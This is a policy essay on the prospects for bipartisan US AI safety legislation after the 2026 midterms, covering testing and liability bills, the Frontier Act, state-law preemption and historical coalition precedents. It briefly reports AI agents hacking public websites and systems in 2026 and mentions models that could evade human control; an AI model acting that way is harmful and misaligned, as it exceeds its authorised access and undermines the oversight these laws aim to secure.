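Democrats began promising AI bills within days. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) reports that they plan to protect consumers from the electricity costs of data centres, require independent testing of advanced models, and clarify when companies are liable for harm. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is preparing the bills on testing and liability. Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants AI executives to testify under oath. Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to lead the House Science Committee,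 promised "responsible regulations" that would also foster innovation.

The party's leaders have been less specific about safety. Chuck Schumer, who expects to become Senate majority leader, named electricity costs as one of his priorities. Hakeem Jeffries, the party's nominee for speaker, said in September that Congress must "act urgently" on AI (ABC News' *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI* (2026)). Since the election, he has built his agenda around the cost of living and holding officials accountable. Electricity bills fit into that agenda more easily than model testing does.

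Victory speeches had a similar emphasis. In the sample Hendrix (2026) collected for *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*, Sherrod Brown of Ohio told supporters that he did not work for data centres, and several others attacked Elon Musk. Jon Ossoff of Georgia did mention the risk of human extinction. Mark Warner of Virginia named AI safety along with data centres and jobs, and said the subject was too important to leave to Trump and "a few of these tech bros". That line is popular among Democrats, but it makes AI safety sound like a Democratic cause.

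Trump has shown no sign of accepting mandatory rules. Three days after the election, he offered to work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. In *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, McQue (2026) expects stiff opposition from his administration.

Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 votes in a full House. Even if Democrats win the three undecided seats and vote together, they will need 28 Republicans. The election removed some of the most likely partners, including Fitzpatrick and Senator Susan Collins of Maine.

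Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, nevertheless thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Democrats could attach AI rules to one of the bills that Congress must pass every year, which Trump would find harder to veto. A serious accident involving AI could also win over enough Republicans to override a veto.

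## Does AI safety share the features that kept other coalitions together?

AI safety has several of the features that other coalitions relied on, but it lacks the three with the strongest evidence. The table ranks the nine features by strength of evidence and names the earlier case that AI most resembles on each. It covers federal rules against catastrophic harm from advanced AI, and child safety and data centres would score differently.

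| Feature | AI safety | Closest earlier case |
|---|---|---|
| No core party group has much to lose | Absent | Climate legislation |
| No president or party claims the issue | Absent | Nuclear freeze |
| The reform loosens government control | Absent | Climate legislation |
| Each side has its own reasons | Present | Prison reform |
| In-party messengers support the cause | Present | Prison reform |
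| Opponents come from both parties | Present | Housing |
| Single-issue groups lead the campaign | Partly present | Nuclear freeze |
| Supporters divide the reform into small bills | Partly present | Housing |
| Ordinary voters can see the benefits | Absent | Climate legislation |

### Where the resemblance is real

Twenty organisations wrote to the Senate's leaders in September 2026 to ask for mandatory safety standards set by the government, independent evaluations of advanced models, and a federal minimum that would leave states free to go further. Americans for Responsible Innovation published the letter (ARI 2026). Its signers ranged from the consumer group Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and they could ask for the same law without agreeing on why they wanted it.

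However, the AI letter's signers lean left. The Fraternal Order of Police and the American Conservative Union backed the First Step Act, and few of the letter's signers would surprise a Republican senator in the same way.

Republican messengers are easier to find in Congress. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists three bills with a sponsor from each party, including Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's bill on federal testing. A bill from Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, would require companies to build in a "kill switch" that a person can use. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan have a broader bill, the Frontier Act. But Charles Colson and Pat Nolan had decades to make prison reform respectable among conservatives, and no president was telling their audience that the problem was imaginary.

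Democrats are also divided. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reports that some want to compromise with Republicans while others want sweeping rules, and that a leading House Democrat undercut a bipartisan draft. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen suggest in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI may want a slowdown because they are spending so much money, and ask why Congress should panic when it could use existing laws. As with housing, these divisions make it harder for the party to adopt a single position.

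Advocates have only partly kept their demands narrow. The signers of the September letter left whistleblower protection and children's chatbots for other bills. The kill-switch bill is also fairly narrow, since it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The main Senate draft, however, was much larger.

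### An industry and a president on the other side

Climate legislation failed partly because coal and oil companies, which had a lot to lose, had allies throughout the Republican Party. Many AI developers and their investors also have a lot to lose, and they have courted both parties. But the AI companies are less united than the coal and oil companies were. Anthropic has paid for advocacy in favour of safeguards, and Ortutay and Sanders note that even leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up.

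Such corporate support may be worth less than it appears. In 2007 General Electric, DuPont and other large companies joined environmental groups in asking Congress to limit carbon emissions. Two years later, only 5% of House Republicans voted to do so. AI companies that ask for rules also meet suspicion from both left and right. Wimbish and Dayen suspect a financial motive, and Trump asked in a social media post when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". The climate precedent therefore still applies, though it is somewhat less discouraging because the AI industry is divided.

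In the same 14 September post, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". He compared it to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, which most of his supporters regard as partisan attacks. A Republican who accepted the comparison would have to see worry about AI as disloyal.

Many elected Republicans did not accept it. More than a dozen told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Among voters, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious in a YouGov poll taken a few days after the post (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). A single poll can't show how much of that 24-point gap Trump caused.

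The nuclear freeze is the closest precedent for a coalition that faces a president's opposition, and it is mildly encouraging. In 1983, 36% of House Republicans voted for the freeze resolution although Reagan opposed it. But the resolution didn't require anyone to do anything, so it was easier to vote for than a law that imposes costs on companies. Housing reformers could ignore Trump's attack in 2020 and keep working in the states. That is harder for AI safety advocates, because Trump has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

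Democrats could make the problem worse by claiming the issue as their own. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported on 5 December that they have begun to talk about more than consumer harms.

### New rules, and a rival who might ignore them

A libertarian could support shorter prison sentences or legalizing duplexes without giving up a principle. A safety rule gives the government a new power over private firms, so AI safety advocates can't use the small-government argument that won over many conservatives on prisons. Dagan and Teles had already doubted that their model would work for policies that need more regulation.

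But Republicans accepted a new restriction on an unpopular business, large housing investors, as part of the 2026 housing law. AI companies are unpopular enough for a similar deal, since 74% of Americans don't trust the companies' leaders, according to a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). It is harder to find something to offer in return. The obvious candidate is a national override of state AI laws, but advocates would lose some of their own allies by offering it.

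The arms control treaties of the Cold War show that rivals can agree to limit their weapons, but those treaties bound Moscow as well as Washington. A US law requiring safety tests would bind companies that operate in the United States but not a laboratory in China, so a hawk has less reason to vote for it than for the INF Treaty.

Trump could also reassure sceptical senators about restraint on AI, as hawkish presidents did with nuclear treaties, but he has refused. A Democratic president who wanted an AI treaty with China would probably have to offer those senators something in return for their support, as Obama tried to do with New START.

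The public is less preoccupied with the AI race against China than Trump is. In an AP-NORC poll, slightly fewer than half of adults said it was highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while far more said the same about keeping AI under human control.

Some safety rules can also appeal to hawks. The Nunn-Lugar programme won their votes because it made the United States safer without reducing its own arsenal. Testing whether a model could help a foreign government attack the power grid has a similar appeal. Rivalry with China is a serious obstacle to a pause or a treaty, but a smaller one to testing.

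### Everything else that people call AI

Someone who worries about "AI" may be thinking of lost jobs, children's chatbots, biased hiring software, copyright, electricity bills or machines that escape human control. Prison reform had a similar problem on a smaller scale when the fight over the police after 2020 hurt it.

Jacobson and colleagues explain that people may not bring old party loyalties to AI if they define it as a new problem. But if they describe it as making an existing problem worse, they bring in the parties' positions on that problem. That can help the coalition, as with children's safety, or hurt it, as with racial bias. AI safety is connected to more disputes over related issues than prison reform was, and its advocates control few of them.

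A coalition's most radical members can cause similar trouble. The closest AI equivalent of "defund the police" may be Bernie Sanders's recent call for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Sanders starts from a better position than the police abolitionists did, because most adults, including a narrow majority of Republicans, already think AI is developing too fast. Some of the loudest radicals on AI are on the right, such as Joe Allen of Steve Bannon's podcast.

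Opponents can still present a modest testing bill as a step towards a ban, just as opponents of justice reform presented modest changes as steps towards abolishing prisons. Cautious prison reformers could truthfully deny wanting abolition, but some AI safety advocates do want a pause or a ban, so they can't make a similar denial. However, the industry's allies would oppose testing even if Sanders kept quiet.

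The worst harms from AI are also still forecasts that few people can check for themselves, as the harms from climate change were when the parties divided over it. But climate change became visible over decades, and an AI disaster could happen in a day.

### One testing bill in several versions

Suppose Congress considers a bill that mainly requires developers to have an independent body test any very capable model before release, to see whether it could help build weapons, carry out cyberattacks or evade human control. If the model fails, a federal agency may delay its release. The bill starts with public goodwill, judging by the survey that Baeza Garcia reports. Each party has its own reasons to support it, and there are Republican sponsors. But it adds regulation, costs a rich industry money and offers voters a benefit they may never notice, and Trump would probably veto it.

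If Democrats win the three undecided seats, overriding a veto would take 28 of the 173 House Republicans, or 16%. The testing bill would get about 9 Republican votes if the party supported it at the same rate as the 2009 climate bill (5%), and about 62 at the rate for the nuclear freeze (36%). The bill could therefore reach the override threshold in the House with far less Republican support than the housing law had, but it would need a larger share than the climate bill got.

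This assumes that every Democrat votes yes. If one in ten Democrats voted no, the bill would need 54 Republicans, or 31%. It would also need a two-thirds majority in the Senate.

Adding a test for racial bias to a bill meant to stop dangerous AI releases would please civil rights groups, but judging by the state laws of 2019–22, it would lose Republican votes. Requiring companies only to publish their test results would probably gain Republican votes, since legislators in those years accepted disclosure more easily than stronger measures, but it would remove the bill's power to stop a dangerous release.

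The Senate draft of September 2026 shows how quickly a bill can grow. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm), let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The override might attract Republicans who want a single set of national rules. But it would violate the condition that the 20 organisations set in their letter, and could lose the support of the Republican governors who defended state laws in 2025.

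Geoffrey Cohen's experiments suggest that many voters would judge the bill by who sponsored it. If Sanders were the lead sponsor, Republicans would take that as a sign that the bill was not for them. Hawley would help more, but his colleagues already know that he distrusts technology companies, so they would learn little about this bill from his support.

Support from Ted Cruz, who led the defence of the ban on state AI laws, would be more persuasive for the same reason that a hawk's endorsement helps a treaty. He worked on the Senate bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, until their talks stopped in September. Cruz told Everett and Gold that he was "frustrated" by the lack of agreement. He could demand major concessions and then vote no, as Jon Kyl did on New START.

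The election has made Cruz less central because he will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee in January. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, has published her own principles, which include a federal role in testing (Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026)). The next bill is therefore more likely to reach Republicans as a Democratic proposal.

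**Enforcing agency.** In the survey of state legislators, Republicans were much less willing than Democrats to give government more expertise in AI, so a new regulator would have trouble winning Republican support. Hawley and Blumenthal would put their programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories. Moran and Lieu chose Homeland Security. Using either department makes the bill look more like national defence than business regulation. This is an example of the subsystem shopping that Jacobson and colleagues describe.

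The same choice could worry Democrats, who may not want Trump's appointees to decide which company can release a model. Trump has taken control of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and his administration has quarrelled with Anthropic over its safeguards. Leaving the tests to independent bodies and publishing the results would make favouritism easier to detect, but someone in government would still have to act on those results.

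Of these changes, the choice of sponsor and agency could plausibly raise Republican support for the bill from the level climate policy gets towards the level the nuclear freeze got. Every version still adds regulation and faces opposition from the industry.

### Would a serious accident unite the parties?

Solender observes that the parties in Congress now work together most often in response to crises. He cites the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws of 2021–22, which followed the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol. But a crisis can produce enough votes to pass a law and still leave the parties far apart. Nearly all Democratic senators who voted supported these laws, compared with only 31% to 39% of Republicans. The gaps between the parties were 61 to 69 percentage points, similar to the gap on New START.

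Whether a crisis unites the parties seems to depend on the kind of crisis. After foreign terrorists attacked the United States in September 2001, the Senate passed the Patriot Act by 98 votes to 1. In March 2020 it passed a very large pandemic relief law by 96 to 0, but voters were already dividing. The political scientists Shana Gadarian, Sara Goodman and Thomas Pepinsky surveyed 3,000 Americans that month and found that Democrats and Republicans differed in both their behaviour in response to the virus and their views on policy.

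Research is mixed on whether mass shootings increase support for gun control in both parties. Benjamin Newman and Todd Hartman found in 2017 that people who lived near a mass shooting were more likely to support gun control, whatever their party. In 2019, David Barney and Brian Schaffner re-examined the question, partly with surveys that interviewed the same people more than once, and found that a nearby shooting tended to make Democrats more supportive and Republicans less so. Guns were already a deeply partisan subject, so the second result may be a better guide for AI safety if AI becomes one too.

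Cross-party cooperation on AI safety had a small test in 2026. That summer, groups of AI agents hacked into public websites and systems, and in September current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about existential risks. Politicians moved closer together at first, and on 10 September *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. Trump published his "hoax" post four days later. The next day, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (Roll Call, 2026) called consensus elusive, and by the end of the month the main Senate talks had stopped. Trump's post was probably not the only reason, since Cruz and Klobuchar also had to agree on a text.

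Democratic and Republican voters may have moved apart during the same months. In a poll that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. In AP-NORC's poll in late September, the gap was 22 points. The two pollsters asked different questions, which could account for some of the change, but these polls give no sign that the incidents made Republicans more worried.

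The response to a worse incident would probably depend on whom people blamed. If a hostile government used AI to attack American hospitals, the parties might unite as they did after the September 11 attacks, though perhaps behind retaliation or faster AI development instead of safety rules. If an American company lost control of its model while Trump was president, Democrats would quote his "hoax" post and many Republicans would defend him. Enough Republicans might still vote for a safety law to pass it, as they did with the 2022 gun law, while their voters became more suspicious of the subject.

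Advocates can prepare for an accident before it happens. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, recommends drafting rules that have no chance of passing today, so that they are ready when an incident changes politicians' minds. Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar benefited from similar preparation after the Soviet coup of 1991, because Ashton Carter had already studied the danger when they needed to persuade their colleagues.

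## Should AI safety advocates try to stay outside party politics?

AI safety advocates can't stay out of politics, because they want governments to restrain some of the world's richest companies. But they can still choose to stay outside party politics, by working with politicians of either party who support safety rules and not making their cause depend on either party's success.

Some Democrats would like to tie AI safety more closely to their party. In a letter published on 19 November, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado told the two candidates for Senate majority leader that Democrats had "a two-year audition" before the next presidential election (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). In the letter, which does not mention Republicans, he named AI safety as one of three priorities the party should deliver. He also suggested a special Senate committee on AI, partly to position Democrats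 as the party Americans trust to act in their interests.

### The argument for independence

The argument for staying outside party politics has four premises: power alternates between the parties, safety rules have to last, one hostile party could block them, and advocates' conduct affects whether a party becomes hostile.

Power alternates quickly between the parties. Since 2009 there have been four periods when one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and each time that party lost at least one chamber at the next midterm election.

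How long rules need to last depends on when dangerous AI arrives. Someone who expects it within two or three years may prefer a strict law now to a milder one that survives until 2040. But a company that expects a rule to disappear has reason to put off complying, and a testing agency will struggle to keep experts if its future depends on the next election.

A rule can also be lost while the party that passed it stays in power. Colorado, which Democrats control, passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department sued. Before any court ruled, the Democratic governor signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

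One party's hostility could block a federal law. Hickenlooper expects Democrats to hold at most 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to agree, and overriding a veto would take at least 11. One party's hostility is less of an obstacle in the states. California, New York and Illinois, all under Democratic control, have passed safety laws for the most powerful models without needing Republican votes.

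The premise about advocates' conduct has the least support. In the earlier cases, presidents, industries and politicians' ambitions usually mattered more than anything advocates did, and more tactful safety groups probably would not have prevented Trump's "hoax" post. But even a small effect could matter. If a bill depends on four senators, losing one of them over advocates' poor choice of allies could defeat it.

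### The case for choosing a party

Some of the largest reforms have passed on party lines, including Barack Obama's health care law. Senate Democrats spent months in 2009 negotiating with Republicans, but the law would not have passed if they had insisted on Republican support.

A party that expects an issue to win it votes also provides things advocates can't easily get themselves, including volunteers, advertising and time on the floor of Congress. Bills without a determined party behind them can wait a long time. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). That month, House Democrats asked the Republican speaker to delay a recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026).

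Consensus can also take longer than advocates think they have. Charles Colson founded his prison ministry three decades before the Texas reforms of 2007, and anyone who expects dangerous AI before 2030 can't wait that long.

This is a strong case in the states, and it may become strong in Washington if Democrats win the presidency in 2028. Until January 2029, however, no federal law can pass without Trump's acceptance or two-thirds of both chambers. If time is short, advocates therefore have a reason to look for Republican votes now. Choosing a party would get them hearings and subpoenas during those two years, but not a federal law.

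### Two party-line laws after power changed hands

Obama's health care law survived a repeal attempt in July 2017, when Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress. The repeal bill failed in the Senate by 49 votes to 51 because three Republicans opposed it. By then about 20 million people had gained insurance, and they would have noticed losing it.

Democrats passed clean energy tax credits in 2022 without any Republican votes, and many of the credits did not survive. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their leaders to keep some of them because companies were already investing in their districts. In July 2025 a Republican Congress still ended the credits for electric cars and cut short those for new wind and solar farms, but it kept the credit for existing nuclear plants. All these credits came from the same party-line law, so Republican support for nuclear power is a more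 likely reason for the difference than the way the law passed.

A party-line law can evidently last if voters would miss it or the other party comes to like what it does. Few voters would notice the repeal of a testing requirement for AI models. The requirement would be harder to repeal than a tax credit, because the budget procedure that lets the Senate pass bills with a simple majority covers only measures that mainly affect taxes and spending. But a hostile president could stop enforcing it.

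### Taking no position on other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety organisations should take no position on "hobby politics", such as immigration or the Middle East, and that their most public staff should keep quiet about these subjects. It gives the example of an astronomer who finds an asteroid that may hit the Earth and then keeps posting about zoning, which would make her audience begin to wonder how real the asteroid was. The essay makes an exception for the politics that safety requires, such as treaties and the regulation of computing power.

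One reader replied that shunning the left had already done harm, because safety-minded people had joined AI companies and helped them race instead of opposing them from outside. Someone else answered that much of the left still thinks AI is a scam. Another commenter pointed out that many people in the movement think these problems share a common cause, so they don't see other subjects as distractions.

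The rule has few drawbacks and probably prevents some needless quarrels, but advocates who follow it still can't hide that their central demand is for regulation. The rule also gives little guidance on jobs and children's chatbots, which are neither hobbies nor part of preventing catastrophe.

### Keeping the issue quiet

Advocates could try to avoid giving party leaders a reason to take sides. AI was too prominent for that by the 2026 election, but individual measures can still go largely unnoticed. Whittlestone suggests policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal the government already has. For example, faster vaccine development would help against a pathogen designed with AI, and government teams that track what AI can do are useful to defence planners. She insists that the policies genuinely serve the government's goal, because advocates who introduced safety rules under a false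 pretext would damage their own integrity.

Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object to making AI policy out of public view. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, sought support from both parties in 2023, but they call it a consequential mistake that he held much of the Senate's work on AI behind closed doors. The private meetings did not produce quick results, as Congress had still passed no major AI law by February 2026, according to Axios' *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026). Culpepper's research on quiet politics suggests that closed meetings would also favour companies. The quiet approach is better suited to research funding and emergency planning than to a rule that lets the government stop a product.

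### Joining populists and opponents of data centres

Populists and opponents of data centres offer many angry voters, which the quiet approach lacks. The alliance helped defeat the ban on state AI laws in 2025, and the groups still want some of the same things. For example, the AI Now Institute's *Resist Industry-Written Federal Standards*, from a website about data centres, urges resistance to weak federal rules that would block stronger state ones.

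One objection is that data centres divide Congress by party far more than safety does. Another is that allies can limit what safety groups are free to accept. Most allies would gain nothing from a federal law on catastrophic risk, and they would lose something if it overrode state laws they cared about. This conflict had arisen by the summer of 2026.

### The bargain over state laws

On 4 June 2026 three House Republicans and three House Democrats, led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. The plans would have had to cover the security of unreleased models and the dangers of using models inside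 the company. Violations could cost $1 million a day, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft also protected whistleblowers and provided for independent verification, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

In return, for three years the law would have overridden state laws that specifically regulated AI model development. States could still have regulated how people used AI. Trahan's office said that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal standards.

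Safety groups rejected the trade. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, called overriding state laws a "generational mistake" that would stop legislators from dealing with new harms. His group ran advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's sponsors for working across party lines and addressing loss of control, but he said a national standard should protect at least as much as the state laws it overrides. House Democrats also rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

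### Leicht's criticism

In *The Flood*, an essay written the following month, Anton Leicht argues that the safety groups dismissed real gains. He calls the draft a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with stronger enforcement and more money for the government's AI testing centre. The advertisements against Trahan linked the override to murders and school shootings without discussing these provisions. One showed a candlelight vigil for dead children.

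Leicht liked the draft but doubts that it could have passed. He worries more that the next politician who cares about safety and is willing to make trade-offs may conclude that a new idea will bring "a stern talking to and an ad to go with it". He thinks the groups tied themselves to unions, child-safety campaigners, populists and other allies who are good at stopping bills and would never accept this kind of deal.

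His remedy is a wider range of organisations, with separate groups that can speak to security hawks, free-market conservatives and left-wing populists. They would sometimes fight each other, which he considers healthy because nobody knows which safety policy is best. Employees of AI companies are about to become rich as their employers sell shares to the public, and many will want to spend money on safety. If all that money goes to one cluster of left-of-centre groups, opponents will have a single target.

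Leicht fairly presents the case against his own position. Democrats are likely to lead on technology regulation, and a Democrat can't easily win against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, so a single well-funded coalition with those allies may be the realistic choice. More groups would also make it easier for companies to find one willing to endorse a weak bill. And populists who already distrust the industry may not care how many organisations its employees' money passes through.

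### Did the groups' gamble pay off?

The groups' public responses are about the bill, not Leicht's essay. He infers that they expected their position to improve with time, because state laws would multiply, voters would pay more attention, and Congress would have to offer better terms.

The terms improved in July, when the same six sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the Frontier Act. It would stop states from imposing new duties on developers only in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It would exempt laws that protect minors, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, provisionally for up to 45 days and then for 90 days at a time.

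In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the override and complained that whistleblowers had no way to report violations. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of another version, which would override only state laws less protective than the federal one. This is close to what 20 organisations had asked the Senate for in September.

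Leicht's fear about frightened politicians is harder to check, because nobody can count the members who might have joined the bill but didn't. Trahan, the target of the advertisements, kept working on the bill and moved towards her critics. All five of her co-sponsors stayed with it in July.

The House has not yet passed the Frontier Act, and in November Targeted News Service carried Trahan's announcement that the full text of her new version was still to come. Any bill that Congress doesn't finish by early January expires, so the sponsors will have to start again. The new terms also give Republicans less. A company that wants one national rule gains little if California's stricter law still applies, and the courts or an agency would have to decide which state laws count as more protective. If Obernolte and his Republican colleagues drop out, the better text that the groups won will no longer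 have cross-party support.

### Requiring sponsors from both parties

A rule that every bill must have a sponsor from each party would have favoured the June draft, which had three sponsors from each. The groups opposed it anyway, and they had reason to on the merits. Having sponsors from both parties shows that a few members can agree, but the rest of their parties may still not support the bill. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, made a similar point in the title of *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026).

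A strict rule requiring sponsors from both parties also lets either party stop a bill by refusing to sponsor it. Advocates could instead seek a Republican sponsor for a fixed period, publish what they offered, and then support the bill without one if nobody accepted.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

From January, Democrats will choose which AI bills get hearings and votes. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who is challenging Schumer for majority leader, promises to advance bipartisan bills, including a requirement that leading AI companies undergo independent evaluation, and to set up a bipartisan joint committee (Giella 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). His plan would give Republicans more room to take part than Hickenlooper's letter does.

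The parties' bargaining positions on state laws have also reversed. Before the midterms, the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* pointed out that Republicans needed seven Democratic senators to override state laws through an ordinary bill, so they would have to offer something in exchange. Now Democrats need Republican votes and Trump's signature to pass safety rules, and a national standard is one of the few things they can offer that he has asked for. Safety groups are under less pressure to accept a poor deal, since a Democratic Congress is unlikely to override state laws without giving something in return. Their position could still weaken if more states back down under legal threat, as Colorado did.

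The larger risk is that both parties come to prefer arguing about AI safety to passing a law. Democrats could pass a strict bill, let Trump veto it and campaign on the veto in 2028. That might help them win, and a Democratic president might then sign the bill. But most Republicans in Congress would have voted against an explicit AI safety bill, many for the first time, and would have to defend those votes. If the choice is between a modest law that Trump would sign and a strong one that he would veto, advocates who expect danger soon should usually support the modest one, provided it leaves states free to do more.

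### If one party claims the issue anyway

Advocates may not be able to stop Democrats from adopting AI safety as a party cause. They could still ask Democratic leaders to start with bills that already have Republican sponsors, such as the federal testing bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, and to let those Republicans take the credit at home. They could also keep funding conservative groups that argue for AI safety on national security grounds, even if those groups win nothing for years. Democrats came back to nuclear power once they had their own reason to support it, and Republicans will need someone to offer them such a reason for AI safety. Leicht observes that opponents would struggle to portray the government's most hawkish AI security officials as safety activists.

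Organisations could divide the work, with some openly supporting Democrats and others maintaining contacts with Republicans. They have to be separate in practice, because each AI super PAC network had one arm for each party, and this did not hide what the two arms had in common.

How the law is drafted matters more once one party is identified with the issue, because the other party will eventually be in charge of enforcing it. The July version of the Frontier Act lets state attorneys general seek fines, so a president who disliked the law could not suspend all enforcement. Such a president could more easily block its emergency powers, because only the commerce secretary, whom the president can dismiss, could order a model halted on the grounds of imminent catastrophe. The outside assessors who check the largest developers must report such a danger within 72 hours, but they could not stop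 the model themselves.
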